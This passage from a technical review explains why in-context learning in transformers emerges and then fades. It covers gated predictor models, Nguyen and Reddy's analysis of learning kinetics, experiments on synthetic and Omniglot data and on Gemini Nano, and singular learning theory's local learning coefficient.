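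$$\frac{k(1-\epsilon C)}{k+(L-k)e^{2\sqrt B}} + \epsilon(C-1) \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; -\log\left((1-\epsilon C)\frac{L-k}{L}+\epsilon\right)$$

The lower bound corresponds to weights as concentrated as B allows, since a match can receive at most $e^{2\sqrt B}$ times the weight of any other item. The upper bound corresponds to equal weights on all L labels. If none of the labels is correct, the loss is $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Neither bound depends on the number of training examples, so more data cannot reduce the loss of $h$ below the lower bound. If the entropy of the label is less than that bound, $g$ eventually reaches a lower loss than $h$ as the training data grows.

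### A worked example

The paper plots both errors for L = 8, C = 10, ε = 0.001 and B = 1. The correct label has probability 0.999, and the other nine share the remaining 0.001 equally. This distribution has entropy 0.0101, so the in-weights loss is about $0.0101 + 4.5\log(n_x)/n_x$. With one irrelevant label (k = 1), the in-context loss lies between $0.99/(1+7e^2)+0.009 = 0.028$ and $-\log 0.86725 = 0.142$. If we ignore lower-order terms, the in-weights loss falls below the upper bound after about 176 sightings and below the lower bound after about 1,926. These settings are only illustrative, and none comes from a trained network.

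The logarithm in the in-weights rate needs care. The theorem behind it, in Csiszár and Shields (2004), *Information Theory and Statistics*, bounds the total excess loss over a whole sequence of predictions. Dividing this total by $n_x$ gives the average over all predictions so far, including the poor early ones. The expected error on the next prediction is smaller. van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, give the best guarantee for it as about $(C-1)/(2n_x)$, with no logarithm. At that rate, the curves cross much earlier:

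| How $h$ weights the context | In-context loss | Crossing by average loss so far | Crossing by loss on the next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels equally | 0.142 | 176 sightings | 34 sightings |
| As sharply as B = 1 allows | 0.028 | 1,926 sightings | 255 sightings |

The example also depends heavily on B. When B rises to about 6, the lower bound falls to the entropy of the label. Above that, a predictor that focuses as sharply as it can is never overtaken, even with an irrelevant label in the context. The model predicts transience here because it limits how sharply attention can focus, and Singh and colleagues conjectured that the same limit explains transience in their transformers.

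### How training can set the gate

The ideal gate compares errors on new data, which are not available during training. Chan, Chen and colleagues replace it with a gate that gradient descent can learn. Their argument assumes that training examples arrive one at a time. At step t, the model predicts the current example with parameters fitted only to earlier ones, so its loss on that example is a sample of its test error.

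The argument measures success by regret, the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of examples n, the average gap between the two shrinks to zero. Cross-entropy is convex, so the loss of the mixture is at most the mixture of the losses:

$$\ell(f) \le \alpha\,\ell(g) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(h)$$

The right-hand side is a straight line in α with slope $\ell(g)-\ell(h)$. A gradient step therefore moves the gate towards whichever predictor did better on the current example. Because the slopes add up across examples, the best fixed gate for an input is 1 when $g$ has the lower total loss on it, and 0 when $h$ does. The regret of the whole model is then at most the sum of the regrets from learning the gate, learning $g$ on the examples where $g$ is better, and learning $h$ on the others. Common gradient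 methods keep the gate's regret to the order of $\sqrt{Kn}$, where K is the number of distinct inputs.

Choosing by total loss can cause a later switch than choosing by current test error, because a predictor that starts badly has to make up for its early mistakes. Statisticians call this the catch-up phenomenon. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) shows that methods that allow a switch can then predict much better than ordinary Bayesian averaging. In the example above, the best fixed gate would change between 176 and 1,926 sightings, five to eight times later than the ideal gate. How closely a trained gate follows this delay depends on the algorithm. Exponentiated gradient, one of the methods the paper names, weights the predictors by their total losses. Ordinary gradient descent with the gate clipped to the range from 0 to 1 is less affected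 by past losses and can switch sooner.

The guarantee is also weak when inputs rarely repeat. In Singh and colleagues' data, almost every sequence is new, so K is about equal to n and the bound $\sqrt{Kn}$ grows as fast as n. A useful gate has to apply what it learns from one sequence to others. For continuous inputs, Chan, Chen and colleagues assume a gate with finitely many parameters and a loss that is convex in them, but a transformer's loss is not convex in its weights. The argument shows that a network can learn to choose by test error without measuring it, but experiments are needed to tell whether transformers do so.

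### Tests on synthetic classes

In the synthetic task, each class is a random direction in d = 64 dimensions, and an item is that direction plus Gaussian noise, rescaled to length 1. Five common classes supplied 90% of the queries, and five rare classes supplied the rest. The context was a single pair (L = 1), which came from the query's class in 90% of sequences. The main network was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. To estimate the error of each strategy separately, the researchers trained two more transformers, one on contexts that never contained the query's class and one on contexts that always did. They tested ICL by shifting the labels within the common and the rare classes, so that a stored answer would be wrong.

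With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.2 per coordinate, the main network used the context when its training set was small and lost this ability as the set grew from $2^6$ to $2^20$ examples. This happened at the set size where the network trained without useful context became about as accurate as the one trained with it. ICL faded first for common classes, so at intermediate sizes the same network used its weights for common classes and the context for rare ones.

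At σ = 0.4, ICL did not fade at any training-set size. The noise vector is then about three times as long as the class direction, which makes recall difficult and raises its error. The noise barely changes the error of copying, because a context with only one pair requires no search for the match. This difference makes the case favourable for the model.

Increasing the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 made ICL persist to larger training sets, although it still faded. The model predicts this delay and also suggests how large it should be. Each rare class appears in a nineteenth as many queries, so seeing it a given number of times takes 19 times as many examples, and the larger number of labels should slow the table's learning further. The paper does not compare the size of the delay with this prediction.

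Irrelevant labels also had the expected effect. With L = 4, the transformer relied more on the context as the number of matching pairs rose from one to four, and with only one it never learned ICL. Attention patterns changed along with behaviour. After training on $2^{10}$ examples, the first layer attended mainly to the context label, and after $2^{20}$ mainly to the query. Chan, Chen and colleagues also trained a version of the gated model, with small neural networks for the table and the gate. Its gate moved towards the in-weights predictor as that predictor became the more accurate of the two. A recurrent network showed similar trends, whereas the recurrent networks in the 2022 study, which had eight pairs to search, stayed at chance.

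These experiments mostly vary the size of the training set, not the length of training. Each run had at least 50,000 updates of 32 examples, so it went through even the largest set, of about a million examples, more than once, and through a set of 64 at least 25,000 times. The regret argument applies only when every example is new, so it covers neither case. The experiments also count wrong answers, while the error bounds concern cross-entropy. When items and labels are noiseless, a lookup table gives the right answer after seeing an item once. If a transformer needs to see it hundreds of times, the delay comes from how the transformer learns, not from the statistical uncertainty that the table's error formula describes.

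### Tests on handwritten characters

The Omniglot version had 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones, with two pairs in the context and up to a million training examples. ICL appeared only on the rare characters and then faded as the training set grew, even without added noise. In another test, networks trained on one drawing of each character could also use the context with unseen drawings, so this ability did not depend on having memorized the images.

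Here the researchers also followed individual networks during training. ICL on the rare characters again rose and then declined. After 100,000 updates, a typical rare character had been the query about 200 times, while a common character reached that count within the first 200 updates. This would explain why ICL on common characters was never visible, because any such phase would have ended almost immediately.

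One result, from training with very noisy images (σ = 1.0), goes against the theory. The network trained without useful context never became more accurate than the network trained with it, so the model predicts that ICL should persist. The main transformer still lost ICL as the training set grew, which Chan, Chen and colleagues call their most surprising case. One possible reason is that a real gate cannot treat every input separately. Common characters made up 90% of the queries, and a preference for in-weights prediction learned on them could spread to rare characters. The authors raise this possibility in their appendix but did not test it here.

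### Memorized cities in Gemini Nano

The last experiment used Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters. Chan, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on eight questions about where a person lives, four with real names and cities and four with invented ones. The prompts contained no clue to the answer, so the model had to memorize it. After fine-tuning, the model answered six of the eight correctly, including all four with real names and cities. The original model had answered none correctly.

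They then put a conflicting statement before each question, for example that Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg, an invented city. The original model repeated Kjheergg all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times. Twice it gave the memorized city (Kingston for Kaitlyn, and an invented city for an invented name), and twice it produced a garbled name. It followed the context for both names whose cities it had failed to memorize, as expected if the model chooses between context and memory separately for each input, though two cases are very few.

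The wording of the conflicting statement also mattered. When it named Toronto, the fine-tuned model nearly always followed the context. When it named Hajdúszoboszló, a small Hungarian town, the model sometimes answered Budapest, which was neither in the prompt nor among the memorized answers. A gate that selects one of two complete answers would not produce Budapest or the garbled names, so the strategies seem to mix within a single answer.

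Fine-tuning clearly weakened the model's use of context, but the cause is uncertain. None of the eight training prompts contained the answer to its question, so the model may have learned to answer questions of this form from memory in general. Fine-tuning on the same names with the answers included in the prompts would have helped to separate this effect from that of memorizing particular cities. The experiment is also weak evidence about transience in ordinary training, where contexts that contain the answer continue to appear.

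### When both strategies can be perfect

The model predicts that ICL fades when IWL ends up with the lower error. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, however, both strategies could in principle be perfect. Chan, Chen and colleagues say their theory leaves this case open because they cannot tell which strategy has the lower error at any point in training. A transformer trained only on useful contexts may still learn to memorize, in which case its error would not measure ICL.

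They ran this case with ten million training examples, no noise and a match in every context. On the synthetic data, ICL did not fade even after millions of updates. On Omniglot, it weakened after a few million but never disappeared. Each synthetic context contained only the matching pair, while half of each Omniglot context was irrelevant. If attention always puts some weight on the irrelevant half, ICL keeps a small error floor on Omniglot, and the model's prediction of transience applies again. This explanation fits both outcomes, but nobody has measured the floor.

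Label noise can break the tie in either direction. Suppose there are two labels, and an item has its less common label with probability $p < 1/2$. Recall is then wrong with probability $p$, but the error rate of copying depends on how the labels are drawn. If the context and the query always share a draw, copying is perfect. If their draws are independent, copying from a single match is wrong whenever the two labels differ, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.1$, copying from independent draws is wrong 18% of the time, compared with 10% for recall. The usefulness of a context therefore depends on how many errors its labels contain and how those errors are related to errors in the query's label.

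When the two predictors end up with exactly equal errors, the regret argument suggests that ICL should persist if it was learned first. The strategy that was learned faster has the lower total loss, and equal errors later don't change that difference, so a gate that compares totals would keep choosing it. This agrees with the synthetic result but not with the complete loss of ICL that Singh and colleagues saw, unless copying in their networks was slightly worse than recall.

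Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, examined a similar tie. In their Omniglot task, every character has one of two labels, and one of the two context pairs matches the query. When the context labels were always correct and the characters' labels never changed during training, their transformers still relied far more on the context than on their weights after 50,000 steps. This gives some support for persistence, but it is a weak test because ICL in Singh and colleagues' networks was still improving after ten times as many steps.

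Ku and colleagues attribute the initial choice to the total loss accumulated over training while learning each strategy, which is similar to the totals in the regret argument. Copying accumulated less loss than memorizing labels for 1,623 characters. They then reduced the number of characters to 100, in a setting where 95% of context labels were correct and the characters' labels changed slowly. The networks started with IWL and later switched to ICL, the reverse of the usual order.

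A network can stay on the worse strategy for a long time because the better one is harder to learn. *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) shows this in state space models, which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory of fixed size. ("Gating" in the title means the decay of this memory, not a choice between predictors.) Each of M items has a usual label, but a fraction $q$ of the labels in the context are flipped at random, and the correct answer is the label shown in the context. Memorizing the usual labels gets most answers right, but copying from the context can get all of them right.

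In a simplified version of the model, learning depends on the fraction $r$ of the matching pair's signal that survives until the query. Memorization grows faster than copying at first if $r$ is below about $\sqrt{(1-2q)/M}$, which is roughly 9% for 100 items and 10% flipped labels. The model still learns to copy eventually, after a time proportional to $1/(r\log(1/r))$ when $r$ is small. Since $r$ shrinks exponentially with the distance between the match and the query, the delay can be very long. A gate choosing between two already trained predictors would pick copying immediately. Chan, Chen and colleagues omit the difficulty of learning the in-context predictor from their analysis, so their model gives no estimate of this delay.

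## Different learning speeds in a one-layer transformer

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Alex Nguyen and Gautam Reddy treat the choice between memorizing and copying from context as a race. The time a network needs to learn to copy is central to their account. The network starts learning both strategies at the same time, and greater task diversity M slows memorization but not copying. If the network memorizes first, no errors remain to drive it to learn to copy. Nguyen and Reddy set out to test the rival explanation that capacity determines the outcome, with a network generalizing when M exceeds the number of answers it can store.

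### The task and its threshold

The training data consist of M items, each a random vector with d = 63 dimensions and length close to 1. Each item has a fixed random label $y$, either +1 or −1. A training sequence contains L = 100 item-label pairs, picked at random from the M, followed by a query that exactly copies one of the L items. The context therefore always contains the query's label, and either strategy can solve the task. As before, the ICL test uses new items, and the IWL test leaves the query's match out of the context. (The paper writes K, N, D and ℓ for M, L, d and $y$.)

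The full network has one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP with 512 hidden units per layer. With almost no weight decay, the strategy it learns changes sharply when the number of training pairs crosses a threshold M* of about 10,000. The network memorizes the pairs and never acquires ICL when the number is well below M*, and it acquires ICL and shows no IWL when the number is well above. When it acquires ICL, its ICL accuracy stays at chance for a while during training and then jumps to 100%.

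### A head and a memorizer that add

A transformer's MLP processes the output of its attention layer, which makes the two hard to analyse separately. Nguyen and Reddy therefore built a minimal model in which the MLP and the attention layer work independently. Each produces a logit, a single number that is positive when it favours the label +1. The model adds the MLP's logit $z_{\text{mem}}$ and the attention layer's logit $z_{\text{att}}$, so the probability of +1 is $\sigma(z_{\text{mem}} + z_{\text{att}})$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

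The memorizer is an MLP that receives only the query item $x_q$ and outputs $z_{\text{mem}}$. The attention head receives the context and outputs

$$z_{\text{att}} = w\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{e^{\beta\, x_j^\top x_q}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}e^{\beta\, x_k^\top x_q}}\;y_j$$

The scalar β sets how sharply attention concentrates on items that resemble the query. The scalar $w$, which is unrelated to the task vector in regression, sets how much the head's output contributes to the prediction. A real attention head has matrices in place of these scalars. The minimal model keeps only the strengths of matching and copying.

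Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so $x_j^\top x_q$ is about 1 for the match and about 0 for every other item. The match therefore receives a share $e^\beta/(e^\beta + L - 1)$ of the attention. With L = 100, this share is 1% at β = 0 and reaches one half only at β ≈ 4.6. The network has acquired ICL when both β and $w$ are well above 1.

### How memorization slows copying

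Both strengths start close to zero. Assuming that M is much larger than L and L much larger than 1, the average loss near this starting point is approximately

$$\ell \approx \left\langle \log(1+e^{-\varphi})\right\rangle - \frac{c_1}{L}\left(e^{\beta}w - \frac{c_2 w^2}{2}\right)$$

Here φ is the memorizer's logit in favour of the correct label, and the angle brackets denote an average over the M training items. The first term is the loss of the memorizer alone, and the second is the reduction that the attention head provides. Two quantities link them:

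$$c_1 = \langle\sigma(-\varphi)\rangle, \qquad c_2 = 1 - \frac{\langle\sigma(-\varphi)^2\rangle}{c_1}$$

The more important quantity is $c_1$, the average probability that the memorizer gives to the wrong label. It starts at ½ and falls towards 0 as the memorizer learns, while $c_2$ rises from ½ towards 1.

Even at β = 0, when the head just averages all the labels in the context, a small positive $w$ lowers the loss. The query's own label is one of the L labels in that average, so the majority label is right slightly more often than not. The model starts to learn ICL from this weak signal.

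Gradient descent on the loss changes the two strengths at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{L}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{L}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

The hint first makes $w$ positive, which makes β grow. A larger β then speeds up the growth of both $w$ and β, which explains why ICL appears abruptly after a long plateau.

Both rates are proportional to $c_1/L$. The factor $1/L$ reflects how little a single match contributes among $L$ items. Memorization interferes through the factor $c_1$, which is 0.1 once the memorizer gives correct labels an average probability of 90%. The head then learns at a fifth of the speed it would have had without a memorizer. The memorizer slows the head only by reducing the loss from which both learn, not by competing for the same weights. Before ICL appears, the head has almost no effect on the memorizer, because it changes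 the loss only by an amount of order $1/L$.

### The time needed to acquire in-context learning

The simplest case is an unlimited supply of items, which leaves the memorizer nothing to learn and keeps $c_1$ at ½. Let $w$ start at zero and β at a small value $\beta_0$. Early on, $c_2 w$ is small compared with $e^\beta$, so we can drop it. Dividing the first rate by the second then gives $dw/d\beta = 1/w$, and integrating this gives $w = \sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}$. With this expression for $w$, the second equation involves only β:

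$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{1}{2L}\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}\;e^{\beta}$$

The acquisition time is the time β takes to grow from $\beta_0$ to infinity:

$$t_{\text{ICL}} = 2L\int_{\beta_0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\beta}}{\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}}\,d\beta = L\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}$$

Integrating to infinity adds little error because β grows so fast at the end that the last stretch takes almost no time. For L = 100 and $\beta_0 = 0$, the formula gives about 251 time units. Time is proportional to the number of training steps, but the theory does not determine the constant of proportionality. Dropping $c_2 w$ makes the calculated time about a tenth too short.

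The time depends strongly on the starting value $\beta_0$. It rises to 413 units at $\beta_0 = -0.5$ and falls to 152 at $\beta_0 = 0.5$. The dependence is even steeper when $\beta_0$ is far below zero, where the time grows as $L e^{-2\beta_0}$. Small random differences at initialization can therefore greatly change when ICL appears.

With a finite M, $c_1$ falls during training and the head learns more slowly. The quantity that now has to reach $L\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}$ is

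$$I_M(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'$$

This equals $t$ for as long as the memorizer has learned nothing, and afterwards it falls behind. If $c_1$ averaged ¼ over the whole period, for example, acquisition would take 501 units instead of 251. If the memorizer learns every label quickly enough, $I_M(t)$ stops growing before it reaches the required value, and the network never acquires ICL. The condition for generalizing is therefore

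$$L\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0} < I_M(\infty)$$

### The memorization scaling law

The right-hand side of this condition is roughly the time the MLP needs to memorize M labels. Nguyen and Reddy knew of no theory that predicts this time for an ordinary MLP, so they measured it. They trained MLPs without an attention head on 500 to 50,000 item-label pairs, recorded $c_1$ and integrated it. The result was a power law, $I_M(\infty) \propto M^{\nu}$ with ν ≈ 0.7, so doubling M makes memorization take about 1.6 times as long.

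At the threshold, the two sides of the condition are equal. Solving for M gives

$$M^* \propto L^{1/\nu}\,e^{-\beta_0/\nu}$$

Doubling the context length L multiplies the threshold M* by $2^{1/0.7}$, or about 2.7. If the threshold is 10,000 pairs at L = 100, it should be about 27,000 at L = 200. A longer context favours memorization in this task because it makes the match harder to find without making memorization harder. Lowering $\beta_0$ by 0.5 roughly doubles M*, so there should be a range of M in which the outcome depends on the random starting values.

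An exponent below 1 also means that the MLP needs fewer exposures per pair when there are more pairs to learn. The number falls as $M^{-0.3}$, or by about a fifth each time $M$ doubles. The paper does not explain this, but a possibly related effect appears in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026), which trained transformers on random strings of 100 bits. Rarer strings, which the networks mostly learned later, needed fewer presentations. When the researchers replaced all the strings partway through training, accuracy dropped to chance but recovered faster than it had risen at the start, because the networks had become better at memorizing with practice. The experiment does not test the exponent of 0.7, which still rests on measurements of one type of MLP. For a task of the urn type, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta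 and Christensen, 2026) derives from first principles how much data an ideal learner needs in order to memorize, and finds that this amount grows in proportion to $M$.

### Speed or capacity

Training the memorizer alone and checking whether $I_M(t)$ levels off also shows whether speed or capacity sets a network's threshold. If the MLP cannot store all M labels, $c_1$ settles above zero and $I_M(t)$ grows without bound. It eventually passes any required value, so the network acquires ICL however slow the head is. Capacity then sets the threshold, which is the smallest M that the MLP fails to memorize. If $I_M(t)$ levels off, the MLP can store all the labels and speed sets the threshold. M* is then the value of M at which the head learns to copy just before the loss vanishes.

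In Nguyen and Reddy's MLP, $I_M(t)$ levelled off over the whole range they tested, up to five times M*. The network switched to ICL at 10,000 pairs although its MLP could have memorized them almost perfectly, so a lack of capacity did not cause the switch. This finding applies to their network and task, and a smaller MLP might run out of capacity first. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) later reported both a speed threshold and a capacity threshold in a single network trained on Markov chains.

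The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe $I_M(\infty)$ in a finite run. A growing $I_M(t)$ does not prove that the MLP lacks capacity. If $c_1$ fell only as 1/t, for example, $I_M(t)$ would keep growing logarithmically even though memorization would become arbitrarily accurate. The data can also keep $I_M(t)$ growing. When item frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, rare items that the MLP has not yet memorized account for most of the loss. The head can still learn from this loss, which the paper connects with the earlier finding that skewed data can favour ICL.

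### Why in-context learning fades

Above the threshold, the head wins the race but the memorizer does not stop. Once β is large, nearly all attention goes to the match, and the head adds $w$ to the logit of the correct label. The total logit is then φ + $w$. When this is large, the average loss simplifies to $c_3 e^{-w}$, where

$$c_3 = \langle e^{-\varphi}\rangle$$

measures how much the MLP has yet to memorize. It starts at about 1 and falls as memorization proceeds. The factor $e^{-w}$ slows memorization considerably, since the head now gets almost everything right and leaves the MLP little loss to learn from.

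Without weight decay, $w$ can only grow. Its rate of change is $c_3 e^{-w}$, which is always positive, so $w$ increases roughly as the logarithm of time and ICL never fades. Weight decay of strength λ on $w$ changes the loss and the dynamics to

$$\ell \approx c_3 e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = c_3 e^{-w} - \lambda w$$

Prediction errors push $w$ up and the penalty pulls it down. Because $c_3$ changes slowly, $w$ stays close to the value at which the two balance, where $we^w = c_3/\lambda$. The solution is

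$$w = W(c_3/\lambda)$$

where W is the Lambert function, defined as the inverse of $we^w$. The following values are for λ = 0.001:

| Not yet memorized, $c_3$ | Strength of copying, $w$ | Factor by which the head slows memorization, $e^w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.67 | 107 |
| 0.1 | 3.39 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 5.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 1.8 |

ICL fades when $w$ drops to about 1, which happens when $c_3$ is about 3λ. The decline is gradual, because $c_3$ must shrink 500-fold to bring $w$ from 4.67 to 0.57. In the MLP experiments, $c_3$ fell below $10^{-5}$, so memorization can shrink $c_3$ enough for ICL to fade. As the head weakens, it also slows the memorizer less.

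A small positive $w$ still shifts the prediction towards the right answer on new items. But accuracy on the ICL test falls to chance because the MLP's outputs for new items are arbitrary, yet as confident as its outputs for memorized ones, and they eventually outweigh the head's contribution.

This explanation requires heavier weight decay on the attention head than on the memorizing MLP. If the penalty on the MLP were strong enough to keep $c_3$ above a few times λ, ICL would persist. The minimal model's demonstration of transience used a decay coefficient of $10^{-3}$ on β and $w$, partly to make ICL fade within a shorter run, and $10^{-10}$ on the MLP. The full one-layer transformer also lost ICL when decay was heavier on attention. Stronger decay on attention made ICL fade sooner, but very strong decay prevented the network from acquiring it. With very weak decay, ICL did not fade within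 the runs.

The account therefore only partly fits the earlier measurements of transience. Singh and colleagues saw ICL fade without weight decay, which the minimal model cannot produce. The model can explain why moderate decay on the whole network preserved ICL if such decay hampers the memorizer more than the head, and Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a global penalty may affect the circuits unevenly. ICL also lasted longer with decay on the MLP layers alone, as the model predicts. ICL faded with decay on attention alone, but this is weaker support for the model because ICL also faded without any decay.

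The tasks also differ in how closely a query resembles its match. In Omniglot, the two were usually different drawings, which could have made copying slightly worse than recall, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's task they are identical. Their model has no lasting difference in error between the strategies, so it needs weight decay to switch from copying to recall.

### Six tests in the full transformer

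The derivations concern the minimal model, but Nguyen and Reddy tested the resulting predictions in the one-layer transformer, where attention feeds into the MLP. The most demanding prediction was how M* scales with context length L. For each of several values of L, they trained networks at many values of M and fitted a curve to ICL accuracy to find the threshold M*. It grew as $L^{1.41}$, compared with a predicted exponent of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. The prediction came from MLPs trained without attention or context, so the agreement is good evidence that memorization speed sets the threshold. It is also evidence against the MLP's capacity setting the threshold, because the number of labels an MLP can store does not depend on L. The theory predicts how the threshold scales, but not its value.

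To measure the acquisition time, they drew new items and labels at every training step, which made memorization impossible. The median time to reach 95% accuracy on the ICL test grew in proportion to L, as predicted. The same relation held in a two-layer transformer.

The individual times had long tails in both the one-layer and two-layer networks. In the theory, the tails come from $e^{-\beta_0}$, which turns symmetric variation in $\beta_0$ into a skewed distribution of times. The tails are less specific evidence for the theory than the exponent is, because other processes that begin with a long plateau could also produce a few very late runs.

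Near the threshold, the theory predicts that most runs will either acquire ICL early or never acquire it. $I_M(t)$ rises steeply at first and then flattens. If a run's required value is below the plateau, the run will usually reach it during the steep rise. If the value is above the plateau, the run will never reach it. About 250 runs with different random seeds near M* confirmed this prediction. At M = 9,666, runs either acquired ICL early or had not acquired it when training ended after about 450,000 steps.

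Another test removed the hint that starts the learning of ICL. The researchers gave every context exactly 50 labels of each kind, so that no label was in the majority. The loss near initialization becomes

$$\ell \approx \left\langle\log(1+e^{-\varphi})\right\rangle - \frac{c_1}{L}\,w\,(e^\beta - 1)$$

At β = $w$ = 0, the gradient is now zero. The loss falls if both strengths become positive, which leads to ICL, but also if both become negative. When both are negative, the head attends to everything except the match and reverses the sign of the result. This gives the right answer because the other 99 labels add up to the opposite of the missing one. But the signal is very weak, because even if the head ignored the match completely, $w$ would have to reach −99 to produce a logit of 1.

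Across about 20 runs at each M, far fewer networks acquired ICL than on the standard data, and the threshold was much higher. At M = 31,336, three times the usual threshold, many runs never acquired ICL and some settled at intermediate accuracy. A capacity limit would not predict this failure, because balancing the labels does not change how many labels the MLP has to store.

The last test concerns the losses on the two tests, written here as $\ell_{\text{ICL}}$ and $\ell_{\text{IWL}}$. After the network acquires ICL, the loss on new items with a match is about $e^{-w}$. In an IWL test sequence there is no match, so the head copies the label of whichever item happens to be most similar. This label is wrong half the time, and each such error costs about $w$, for an average loss of $w/2$. Eliminating $w$ gives

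$$\ell_{\text{IWL}} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \ell_{\text{ICL}}$$

An ICL loss of 0.01, for example, implies an IWL loss of about 2.3, much worse than the 0.69 a network would get by giving both labels equal probability. After ICL fades, the same relation holds with the two losses swapped, because the MLP then gives high probability to the wrong label for half of the new items. In runs where ICL faded, the measured losses followed these curves closely.

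### Limits of the independence assumption

Nguyen and Reddy call the minimal model phenomenological, meaning they chose it to reproduce the behaviour and did not derive it from the transformer. The successful tests suggest that treating the two circuits as separate is a good approximation in their network. However, the relation between the losses is a limited check on this because its derivation assumes that one circuit's logit is negligible compared with the other's, first the memorizer's and later the head's. It therefore gives little information about the period in between, when both contribute and any interaction would matter most.

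Unrelated items are also only approximately perpendicular. With d = 63, their dot product typically has a magnitude of about 0.13 instead of 0. The more items the context contains, the more likely one of them is to resemble the query by chance. The theory must therefore fail if L becomes large enough at a fixed d, but the paper does not establish how large L must be.

The task makes independence easier to achieve because the query token contains the whole item, so the MLP can memorize its label without attention. For the random bit strings, however, Nguyen and colleagues found that the MLP stored the strings but relied on attention heads to identify which one was in the input. Networks with attention disabled failed to learn the strings. In such tasks, changes in attention also alter how fast the network memorizes, so $I_M(\infty)$ cannot be measured separately and used to predict the threshold.

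In the minimal model, memorization can only delay ICL. But Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that in a two-layer transformer, the two strategies share a circuit and ICL appears sooner when the rival strategy is also available.

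## Loss against complexity in singular learning theory

Regression networks learn ridge regression first, although the memorizing predictor, dMMSE, has the lower loss. The race between memorizing and copying does not explain this order. Carroll and colleagues propose that ridge regression is the simpler solution, and that training favours simple solutions at first and accurate ones later. The idea comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights produce the same function, including neural networks.

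### Counting good weights

Suppose a hidden unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. Doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's output. If the unit never activates, its outgoing weights can take any value. A solution that leaves many weights free fills a larger volume in the space of possible weights than one that needs every weight set precisely.

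This volume matters in Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution $\varphi(w)$, where $w$ now stands for all the network's weights. After $n$ training examples, it gives each setting of the weights a posterior probability proportional to $e^{-n\ell(w)}\varphi(w)$, where the loss $\ell$ is the average negative log probability of the correct outputs. A region's posterior probability is the total over all the settings in it, so a broad region of slightly worse weights can outweigh a narrow region of better ones.

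Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turn this volume into a measure of complexity. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a solution $w^*$ whose loss exceeds $\ell(w^*)$ by less than ε. As ε shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), not the strength of weight decay, for which earlier sections used the same letter. With two weights and the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, λ is 1, so allowing one sixteenth of the excess loss leaves one sixteenth of the volume. With the loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$, λ is ¼, and the same change leaves half the volume. The second solution is simpler in the sense that the weights need less precision. Halving the tolerated loss takes about λ more bits to specify them. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ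 is half the number of weights, and free directions make it smaller.

### When the posterior switches

To compare two solutions, the theory uses the free energy of the region around each, which is the negative logarithm of the region's total weight in the posterior:

$$F = -\log\int e^{-n\ell(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$$

A lower free energy means a higher posterior probability. Weights whose loss exceeds $\ell(w^*)$ by much more than 1/n contribute little to the integral. The remaining weights fill a volume of about $(1/n)^\lambda$, so the integral is roughly $e^{-n\ell(w^*)}n^{-\lambda}$, and

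$$F \approx n\ell + \lambda\log n$$

Dividing by n gives $\ell + \lambda(\log n)/n$, so the complexity penalty shrinks as n grows. Weight decay, in contrast, penalizes large weights equally strongly throughout training and therefore cannot by itself explain why the preferred solution changes.

Suppose the generalizing solution has a loss higher by Δℓ and an LLC lower by Δλ than the memorizing one. The difference between their free energies is

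$$F_{\text{gen}} - F_{\text{mem}} \approx n\,\Delta\ell - \Delta\lambda\,\log n$$

The posterior favours the generalizing solution while this is negative and the memorizing one when it is positive. It switches at

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}$$

With a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 50, the right-hand side is 5,000. The equation then has two roots, but the smaller is just above n = 1, where the large-n approximation does not hold. The larger root puts the switch at about 54,500 examples. The switch is abrupt. A thousand examples before it, the posterior odds are nearly 9,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution, and a thousand examples after it, they are about the same in favour of the complex one. Halving the loss gap moves the switch to about 117,000 examples.

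*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) checked such a prediction in a network small enough to calculate λ exactly. The network compresses six inputs into two dimensions, and its solutions form regular polygons when plotted. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5. With a constant term from the prior included, the formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples. In samples from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. Without the constant, the prediction would be about 445, so the neglected terms can matter considerably when n is small.

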